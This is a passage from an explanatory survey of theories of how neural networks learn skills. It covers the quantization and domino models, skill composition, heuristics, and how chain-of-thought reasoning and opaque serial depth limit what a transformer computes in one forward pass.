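Within a single model, near-zero token losses were by far the most common, but unlearned tokens did not form a second clump at higher losses. There should be two clumps if every token depends on a single quantum, because a token's loss would be high until the model learned that quantum and low afterwards. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

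The researchers also tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. For some tokens, which they called *monogenic* by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most tokens, which they called *polygenic*, the loss improved at several sizes. They suggested that many quanta each add a little to the prediction of a polygenic token, which makes that prediction look much like the work of a bag of heuristics.

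Polygenic tokens make the hypothesis hard to test, because enough small steps can reproduce any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops are uncertain, because the researchers studied only one model of each size and some drops could be noise. More recent evidence somewhat supports the idea of hidden steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured.

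Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta themselves. If two predictions rely on the same mechanism, improving either one should change the same weights. They therefore took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, whatever the numbers were.

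The sizes of these groups give a rough check on the theory. An α of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. In a parity network with a known slope of −1.4, their method returned about −1.1. Errors of this size matter because a slope of −1.24 would make α equal to 0.24, and halving the excess loss would then take 18 times as many quanta instead of 4,200 times as many. The groups are a reasonable catalogue of some things a small model can do, but their sizes are only a weak test of the scaling law.

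### Skills that wait their turn

The quantization model's prediction for training steps assumes that a network learns all its skills in parallel, each at a speed proportional to its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that real networks don't always learn this way. They trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long that the assumption implies. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task just as it finished learning the more common one.

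They traced this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill, which contributes little to the gradient, improves slowly. SignGD, another optimizer, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the network is still learning the common skill, that skill determines almost every direction. Once the network has learned it, the common skill's gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets full-size steps. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, behaves somewhere between the two.

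In the simplified *domino model*, each skill takes the same amount of time and starts when the one before it is complete, like a row of falling dominoes. The time to finish skill *n*, measured from the start of training, is therefore proportional to *n*, whereas in the quantization model it grows as n^(α+1). For α = 0.4, finishing the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long as finishing the first in the domino model and about 630 times as long in the quantization model. Excess loss in the domino model falls as S^(−α), where S is the number of steps, so the exponent for steps equals the exponent for parameters.

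The two predictions can be compared with measurements from the parity tasks, from Pythia and from Chinchilla, a scaling study by DeepMind.

| | α | Quantization model | Domino model | Measured exponent for steps or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity tasks | 0.4 (set by the researchers) | 0.29 | 0.40 | About 0.45 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 originally, 0.37 in a replication |

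Neither model fits all the results well. On the parity tasks, Michaud and colleagues found that learning time grew as p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1), so a skill ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. When Liu and colleagues varied the settings of Adam on the same tasks, the settings that performed best mostly gave exponents between the two predictions. Both models predict faster improvement than Pythia showed during training. For Chinchilla, how well the models fit depends on which analysis of the same data one accepts.

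In the domino model, networks still add separate skills in order of frequency, but they could learn the rare ones much sooner than we would expect from their frequency.

The Chinchilla row also shows that the figure of 4,200 depends heavily on which scaling formula is used. The Chinchilla formula includes a constant for loss that no amount of scaling removes, and its exponent for parameters is 0.34. With that exponent, halving the loss above the constant takes only about eight times as many quanta.

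### Other routes to the same curves

A good fit to a scaling law would be only modest evidence for accumulation, because very different theories predict similar laws. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, describes training as a series of jumps between whole algorithms. At any moment the network runs one algorithm for everything, and a successful jump replaces it with another that makes fewer errors. Barriers of different heights separate the algorithms. If high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, the errors fall as a power law, with equal exponents for data and training steps, as in the quantization model. Gokhale points out that a better algorithm will contain more quanta, so both descriptions could apply to one network. But his theory doesn't require the old parts to survive a jump, and we can't tell from the loss curve whether they did.

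Some theories explain at least part of the curve without a list of skills. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a language model represents many more features than its layers have dimensions. This part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/width. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* presents a model intended to combine the two kinds of explanation. In this model, some datasets consist of discrete clusters, which a network learns one after another, like quanta, and others have a single smooth structure, which it approximates more and more closely.

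Researchers still build on the quantization model, usually after loosening it. In the original version, parameters and data each separately limit the number of quanta a network can learn, but in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on small amounts of text. The penalty for having little data grew with model size. A looser law, in which the two limits interact, fitted their results better than the strict quantization law or the Chinchilla formula. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why architectures that can express more kinds of computation scale better.

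The assumption that quanta are independent is another weak point. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this assumption leaves out how skills depend on one another, and Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a network of dependencies might be more realistic.

### What a quantum can contain

The skills a network adds need not be shallow tricks, because Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to cover both retrieving a fact and carrying out an algorithm. One of their examples is the sum 2534 + 7261, and they note that memorization becomes highly inefficient when the numbers are large enough. In the addition example, each of the 410 overlapping rules could be a quantum, but so could column addition as a whole. Accuracy would rise gradually if the network learned separate rules one after another, but in a single jump if it learned column addition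 as one quantum.

The 100 task bits in the parity experiment have more than 10³⁰ possible arrangements, so a network that answers new inputs correctly can't have memorized the answers. For each subtask it learns, it has an exact and general procedure that covers only that subtask. A programmer would instead write a single parity routine and a table of 500 triples. The experiment did not establish whether the networks share a routine across subtasks in this way, but gradients were on average more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, which hints that the subtasks use partly separate parts of the network.

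Consolidation could also happen within a single skill. Michaud and colleagues cite grokking as a precedent for their assumption that each quantum requires a minimum number of examples. If this threshold works as it did in the ungrokking experiments, a network would have general procedures for common skills and memorized answers for rare ones.

The quantization model, however, doesn't allow for one quantum making others redundant. Column addition helps with every sum, so ranking by frequency would put it ahead of any single range rule. But a network that already has all 410 rules would gain almost no accuracy from it on numbers up to 999. The model's equations treat every quantum as a separate gain, so they can't represent this overlap, which is where consolidation would have to occur. Michaud and colleagues accept that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding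 to it, and that only studies of networks' internals can settle the question.

### Heuristics all the way down

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, extends the idea to everything a network does. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that people can understand, such as a lookup that returns Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower, or a rule that adds to the evidence for a dog when the network detects dog ears and a dog snout. Each layer contains many such functions, and later layers use their outputs.

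The author argues that this is a useful description of all neural network computation, including any search or planning. On this view, networks generalize when they combine heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The author also suggests, with less confidence, that more heuristics and more ways of combining them would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. A quantum would then be either a new heuristic or a new connection between two old ones. In support, the author cites several networks in which researchers have found heuristics, but warns that simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so published research probably overstates how common heuristics are.

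The main objection in the comments under the post is that no evidence could disprove the hypothesis. Given a large enough bag, anyone can break any computation down into simple functions, so the hypothesis fits every possible finding. The author had already conceded this about some versions, but maintained that one could still test the claim that people would be able to understand the resulting breakdown. The commenter replied that simple parts don't guarantee this, since a logic gate is easy to understand but a computer built from logic gates is close to impossible to understand gate by gate. The author answered that automated tools could help and that researchers would probably not need to follow so many heuristics at once.

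The commenter also suggested turning the intuition into a real hypothesis by adding numerical limits, for instance that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below, or that a network uses each one in fewer than five ways. The author agreed that such limits would make the claim stronger, but preferred to wait for more experiments before choosing any.

Another commenter offered a counterexample based on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in text, while a shift of 1 is the simplest. Narrow rules learned from examples should therefore work best on a shift of 13, and a step-by-step procedure should work best on small shifts. Language models that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on smaller shifts, but their accuracy also spiked at 13. The commenter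 concluded that the models combine heuristics with a noisy general procedure.

The author instead proposed that the model has one heuristic for each step from a letter to its neighbour and can chain only a limited number of them, but granted that such a set might count as an algorithm. Much of the disagreement is about what to call an algorithm, since even column addition relies on a memorized table. A network could consist entirely of heuristics in the post's sense and still have consolidated its special cases into one procedure.

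Based on the hypothesis, the author expects AI systems to become very good at some things while remaining bad at others, with fewer sudden jumps in performance. The post quotes an older prediction by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that falls between accumulation and consolidation. Shah expected the heuristics of more powerful systems to become more and more general, but not to separate naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure.

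## The case for composition: skills built from earlier skills

In the quantization model, skills are separate items on a list, but some skills are much easier to learn after others. On the composition view, networks learn skills one at a time, as they do on the accumulation view, but build later skills from earlier ones. The earlier skills stay in place and gain new uses, so the collection becomes more structured as it grows, even if no single procedure replaces it.

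### Demand and difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat give a mathematical version of this view in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They keep the assumption that a network acquires each skill suddenly, but change the rule that sets the order:

priority = demand / conditional complexity.

*Demand* is the share of training examples that require the skill. *Conditional complexity* is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. Learning time is inversely proportional to priority, so a skill takes half as long to learn if twice as many examples require it, or if earlier skills have made it half as hard.

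Their example is a network that has to learn x⁸. Since x⁸ = ((x²)²)², a network that can square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times. Suppose, for illustration, that every example requires x⁸, that learning it directly takes 100 units of training, that learning to square takes 10, and that learning to chain the squarings takes another 15. Squaring then has ten times the priority of the direct method, and the network learns x⁸ after 25 units. This works only if squaring lowers the loss before the network can chain it, because otherwise gradient descent would not train the network to square.

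The theory also offers an explanation for the power law that the quantization model assumes. Suppose each skill supports two more specialized ones, each 2.3 times rarer than the skill it builds on. The frequency of the *k*-th most common skill then falls roughly as k^(−1.2), which is the quantization model's law with α = 0.2. Minniti and colleagues built task hierarchies with α set to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, trained networks of ten widths on them, and measured exponents of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. Composition can therefore produce the same scaling curve as accumulation.

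### When networks skip the earlier skill

Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in a tree to study the order of learning. A task at the top is to compute the parity of two particular bits. A child task is to compute the parity of another pair and combine it with the parent's answer using NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The network receives all the bits and a task label, but no information about which bits matter or which task is the parent. It can learn the parent and reuse its answer, or learn the child as a separate function. Both methods give correct answers on every input, so the second is a shortcut only in that it doesn't reuse the parent's answer.

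In a two-level tree, the researchers changed how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents but kept the tasks the same. Three training runs at each setting gave 96 parent–child pairs.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When child skills were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the parents were still always learned first, so frequency alone didn't set the order. At a ratio of 5, the children were usually learned first despite being harder, so most of them can't have relied on a finished parent skill. The data distribution can therefore determine whether a network has the chance to reuse a skill or learns a separate shortcut for the same function.

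Basic skills such as identifying a noun phrase come up far more often in broad text than specialized ones such as fixing an off-by-one error. This should favour learning the basic skills first. Heavy training on one specialized task reverses that ratio. If the parity result carries over, such training could produce a shortcut even in a model with more than enough capacity to learn the reusable version.

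The parent-first result supports reuse less strongly than the child-first result counts against it. A child task combines two parities where its parent has one, so it would probably take longer to learn even in a network that shared nothing between them. Minniti and colleagues call the parent-first order only "reuse-compatible". In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks, how often a task appeared explained most of the variation in how long it took to learn. A task ten times rarer took about 9.6 times as long, while each further level of depth added only about 14%. They note that this is evidence that depth slows learning slightly, but not that tasks have strict prerequisites or that the network reuses skills internally.

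Their experiment with number names suggests that ordinary training can miss reusable structure. They trained a small transformer on 300 examples of writing numbers in words, such as 346 as "three hundred forty six". On numbers with a run of zeros in the middle, such as 3002, it was right 62% of the time. They then trained an identical network on the same examples, but also rewarded it for matching the intermediate steps of a model built from a hand-written program. Accuracy on those numbers rose to 89%. The architecture could support a more general procedure than the first network learned from the examples alone, although the comparison used only one random start.

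### Narrow skills that need broad training

A more direct test of dependence is to remove the simple tasks from training and see whether the network can still learn the composite one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark did this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using strings of 64 task bits. Each of four simple tasks was to compute the parity of its own four bits, and the composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits.

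When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of that task.

Parity over many bits is hard to learn, as a commenter on Furman's essay pointed out. Here, a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four simple tasks, the composite is just the parity of four values it can already compute.

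If this explanation is right, depth should help, because a later layer can combine what an earlier one has computed. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40 against 19). But the simple tasks also helped networks with a single hidden layer, which have no second hidden layer to combine the results of the first. Some of the benefit must have another source, perhaps that the simple tasks reveal which 16 bits matter.

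Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that developers train some specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, without a broad body of text. Their result shows that a narrow skill can depend on broad training, but not how often this happens outside parity tasks.

### Combinations that never appeared in training

If models build skills out of parts, they should handle combinations they have never seen. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that scaling laws imply this ability. They assume that understanding a passage requires several skills drawn at random from a large set. For example, working out what a pronoun refers to may require both grammar and the knowledge that demonstrations can turn violent.

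Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and making the model and its dataset ten times larger halves this to 5%. If the passages are joined in random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, which matches the smaller model's error rate on single passages. Each joined passage also draws on random pairs of skills, so any guarantee the theory gives for the smaller model on single skills also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills, and a further one to combinations of eight.

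With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered combinations of eight, and 10 trillion tokens of text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Yet the theory implies that if 10 billion tokens are enough for good performance on single skills, 10 trillion are enough for good performance on most combinations of eight.

The argument covers only text like the training text, and it assumes that skills are mixed at random. It also assumes the scaling law without explaining how a network achieves it. Arora and Goyal present this as a way to avoid questions of mechanism, so their theorem would also hold for a model that never ran two separate skills in sequence. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) includes dependence between skills, in a model where a higher-level skill counts as acquired only after its lower-level prerequisites. The paper assumes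 this order, so its model isn't evidence that real networks acquire skills that way.

### The order of learning in language models

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues looked for such an order in real language models. Their *implicit curriculum hypothesis* is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, the long initial phase of predicting text, and that this order is similar across models, with composite skills learned after their components. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", another is to put a word in capitals, and a composite task is to do both, giving "RUNNING".

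Researchers tested saved checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task. They then compared the order in which the models reached that threshold across tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first, then simple operations on text, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The agreement is more impressive because the models had different training data.

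The composite tasks followed the predicted order in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its components, and in 3 it came before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The study's example of the simple version uses a whole sentence, while its examples of the composite versions use a single word, so the component may have been the harder task.

The agreement between models also depends on how the researchers define learning. When they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best accuracy on the task, the mean correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. Emmy Liu and colleagues argue that such relative thresholds mislead, because a model that never gets beyond 10% on a task reaches half its best score at only 5%. This is a reasonable defence of a fixed threshold, but easy tasks tend to reach 80% before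 hard ones in any model, and a two-step task is usually harder than either step. Much of the shared order could therefore reflect how hard the tasks are.

The researchers also tried to predict when a model would learn a composite task from how similar its internal activity on that task was to its activity on others. The predictions were good when the comparison set included other composite tasks, explaining 68–84% of the variation in accuracy over training. When the set included only simple tasks, the average error rose for every model. Composite tasks seem to share something that their components don't capture, possibly a skill of combining. The researchers say the dependencies between tasks come from how the tasks were designed and are not a claim about what happens inside the models.

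### What would count as evidence of reuse

A fixed order of learning shows at most that one ability depends on another, not that both use the same circuit. Even for the same ability, different models can use different circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes three models, each with about a billion active parameters, that almost always identified which of two people receives an object but relied mainly on different kinds of attention head.

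If a composite skill reuses a component, the component's result should appear inside the network before the final answer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such results by translating the residual stream into words at each layer. When a Llama 3 model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often produced the right year without any detectable trace of the director, even on examples where it could answer both steps separately. One model can therefore compose some skills and answer similar questions directly. It also failed many two-step questions whose steps it could answer separately.

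Interventions can test whether a composite skill needs its components. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, some requiring one rule and some requiring several. In one model, they removed the parts that belonged to the circuit for a multi-rule proof but not to the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of multi-rule proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. This is consistent with extra parts connecting existing skills. Showing that the model reuses those skills also requires damaging a single rule's circuit and finding that accuracy falls only on the proofs that need that rule.

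Testing whether two tasks share a skill requires a comparison with unrelated tasks, because large components take part in almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific and overlapped only between closely related tasks. Shared neurons are therefore better evidence of a shared skill than shared blocks. There is some evidence of reuse in language models. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites interventions by Merullo and colleagues that found common computational steps in two different tasks, but it cautions against assuming either reuse or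 its absence in a new setting.

A reusable skill should also work in combination with skills it was not trained with. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that, in experiments, skills that worked well alone often failed together. Training a skill alongside others improved its performance mainly in combination with those same skills. In one test, a retrained skill failed when the researchers replaced the module it had been trained with by a different one that performed the same operation equally well. The skill had apparently adapted to the way the original module represented the answer, so a network may reuse a skill in familiar combinations without being able to use it generally.

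## The case for externalization: the general procedure is in the written reasoning

A model that can't combine two skills in one forward pass may still be able to combine them by writing intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. For example, a model asked for the birth year of a film's director can first write the director's name, which splits the question into two easier ones.

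On the externalization view, language models carry out long general procedures mainly by writing out the steps, as when they work through a sum column by column. The weights only have to determine the next step. The text stores the intermediate results, and token-by-token generation provides the loop.

### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer can do many computations in parallel within a layer, such as comparing every token with every earlier one. But its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence, however long the input is.

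Theorists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of simple logic gates. These are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside trained models. A Boolean circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1).

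*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the number of bits used for each internal number grows at most logarithmically with input length. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. If the number of bits is also fixed, the transformer is limited to the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute the parity of a long string.

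Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as multiplying long binary numbers and adding up long lists of them. In principle, a wide enough network could add long numbers in a single pass, without writing out the columns. Written steps are necessary only for problems whose steps can't be rearranged to run in parallel.

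### Composing permutations of five objects

The standard example of such a problem is following a long list of instructions for rearranging five objects. In the table below, each instruction is a string of five digits that give the old position of each object in the new row.

| Instruction | Effect | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ABCDE |
| 23451 | Moves the first object to the end | BCDEA |
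| 21345 | Swaps the first two objects | CBDEA |
| 54321 | Reverses the row | AEDBC |
| 23451 | Moves the first object to the end | EDBCA |

The order of the instructions matters. If we swap the first two, the row after them is ACDEB instead of CBDEA. A model therefore can't find the answer by counting how often each instruction occurs, although counting is enough for adding a long list of numbers modulo 7.

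If the model writes down the row after every instruction, each step depends only on the latest row and the next instruction. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the list is. A network could therefore carry out a general procedure even if its weights contained only a memorized table.

Without writing, a network can save time by repeatedly merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, which reduces 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. David Barrington proved in 1986 that merging the whole list is as hard as any problem in *NC¹*, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If a transformer of fixed depth could do it for lists of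 every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With written steps, even shallow networks could learn the task. As a control, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding those results back in as input. These networks did much worse, so the extra information in the training labels can't explain the whole benefit of written steps.

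### How power grows with the number of written steps

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any Boolean circuit of T gates. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's two inputs from the text, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. The next forward pass reads this output as input, so the full computation can use more sequential operations than a single pass allows.

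This construction has a weakness as an argument for externalization, because the weights still hold the whole program and the text holds only the intermediate values. The position encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position, store a description of every gate, and each input length needs a different transformer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) gave a construction without this weakness in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A single fixed transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules while moving along an unlimited tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The weights need to hold only the table of rules, because the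 tape's contents can be recovered from the text.

The number of written steps determines how much this adds:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the permutation task, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
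| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the network normalizes its activations and an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens.

The result in the second row holds because there are few possible short texts. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 texts, so a circuit of fixed depth can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With log *n* steps, the number of possible texts grows only as a power of *n*.

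A little extra depth is more powerful than a little extra text. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that depth proportional to log *n* is enough for a transformer to solve the permutation task on a list of *n* permutations, essentially by merging them in pairs. The same is true of determining whether a path connects two points in a graph. The permutation task needs about 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers, so by their estimate 32 layers are enough for 107 permutations and 80 for about 440,000.

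In experiments that fitted this pattern, they trained transformers on a version of the permutation task and measured the longest list each network could process with at least 95% accuracy. Every 4.8 additional layers doubled that length, while doubling the width added only about seven items. A deep model may therefore be able to handle many serial tasks of ordinary length without writing out its steps, so the case for externalization is strongest for long tasks.

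Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that allowing longer chains of thought keeps making new problems solvable. Raising the limit from *n* steps to *n*^1.1, for example, always does so. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, showed, assuming a standard conjecture, that one sufficiently long chain can solve a path-finding problem on which a majority vote over many shorter chains of fixed length does hardly better than chance.

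### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures

Theorists have proved that an immediate answer stays within TC⁰ and that written steps can simulate a Turing machine, but no one has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open problem. If the two classes are equal, a wide enough network could in principle solve any problem in P without written steps. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't compose permutations likewise depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

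Some limits need no such assumption. AC⁰ is provably smaller than P, so written steps add power when the number of bits is fixed. The result of Le and colleagues is also unconditional. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a power of the input length. It also proves that written steps make one such task exponentially easier.

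That last theorem places little restriction on networks of realistic size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives the condition for failure as H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each and p the number of bits. For two layers (L = 2) and a million tokens (n = 1,000,000), the right-hand side is about 1.06, so no network that anyone would build meets the condition. According to the paper, nobody knows whether the limit matters for ordinary benchmark questions, which are a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long.

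### Opaque serial depth

These theorems describe how limits grow with input length, but they don't give a figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of basic operations it can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

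A basic operation takes at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 rounds, one for multiplication and one for the non-linear function. The second takes 4, because it also adds four products. The output takes 3, one for multiplication and two for addition, for a total of 9.

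The researchers calculated that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter model, at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text raises that bound by 20. The actual depths could be lower, since a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might need fewer operations in sequence.

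Low opaque serial depth limits the length of the procedures a network can run internally, but it hardly limits how many heuristics the network can hold. Heuristics can run in parallel, so a wider network can hold many more of them with almost no increase in depth. If developers enlarge models mostly by widening them, scale adds much more room for heuristics than for long internal algorithms.

Other designs could change this considerably:

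| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | With the number of layers, and only logarithmically with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds hidden activations back in place of written tokens | With the number of layers times the number of latent steps |
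| Lasting memory made of activations | No fixed limit |

With 1,000 latent steps, for example, the bound would be about 1,000 times as high. Such a model could run a long procedure without writing any of it down, so the argument that long procedures must appear in the text would no longer apply.

The depth of mainstream models seems to have changed slowly so far. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that across models with public weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The large gains since GPT-4 therefore can't come from much longer chains of unwritten computation, but they could come from better use of similar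 depth or from more written reasoning.

The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if their meanings come from initial training on human-made material, even if later reinforcement learning makes the text hard to follow. A low figure shows that long serial computation has to pass through tokens, but a reader still might not be able to reconstruct the procedure from them.

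### Whether training finds the procedure

The main objection to the theoretical case is that it concerns what transformers can express rather than what they learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature has focused on the former. The objection applies to the simulation results but not to the limits on the forward pass. Those limits hold for every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot remove them. The simulation results show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them, just as the networks of Power and colleagues failed to learn the one-line rule behind some of their tables.

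Supporters reply that written steps also make procedures much easier to learn. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied predictors far simpler than transformers. Each predictor chooses the next token using a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Such a predictor can't compute in one step whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1, but it can if it first writes an intermediate bit *c*, which is 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 2. It then answers 1 if *a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 1.

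Malach proved that chains of such steps can carry out any efficient program, and that a simple predictor can learn to produce them from worked examples. The examples show the correct output of every step, which splits a hard learning problem into many easy ones. Parity over *n* bits, which is very hard to learn from answers alone, becomes learnable with a number of written tokens proportional to log *n*. Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers, and it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right.

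This ease of learning depends on someone supplying the steps, and each step must be very reliable. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 steps below 1%, Malach's guarantee requires an error rate of 0.001% per step. A next-step rule made of rough heuristics would often fail on a long problem.

Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, point out that Malach's construction allows a different predictor at every step, which makes the simulation much easier. They prove that one fixed neuron, applied repeatedly, can run any efficient program, and that it can be learned efficiently from complete worked steps. The neuron needs more weights for larger programs, so here too the weights contain the instructions, which are executed in the text.

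Magen and colleagues also showed that learning such programs from final answers alone is hard in general, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The reply is therefore strongest for procedures that people have already written out, such as the worked solutions in mathematics textbooks.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the model has no examples of written reasoning to copy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that such rewards can still lead a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data. When Mirtaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train transformers on their path-finding problem, the written reasoning gradually became longer.

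## Does grokking occur outside small, closed tasks?

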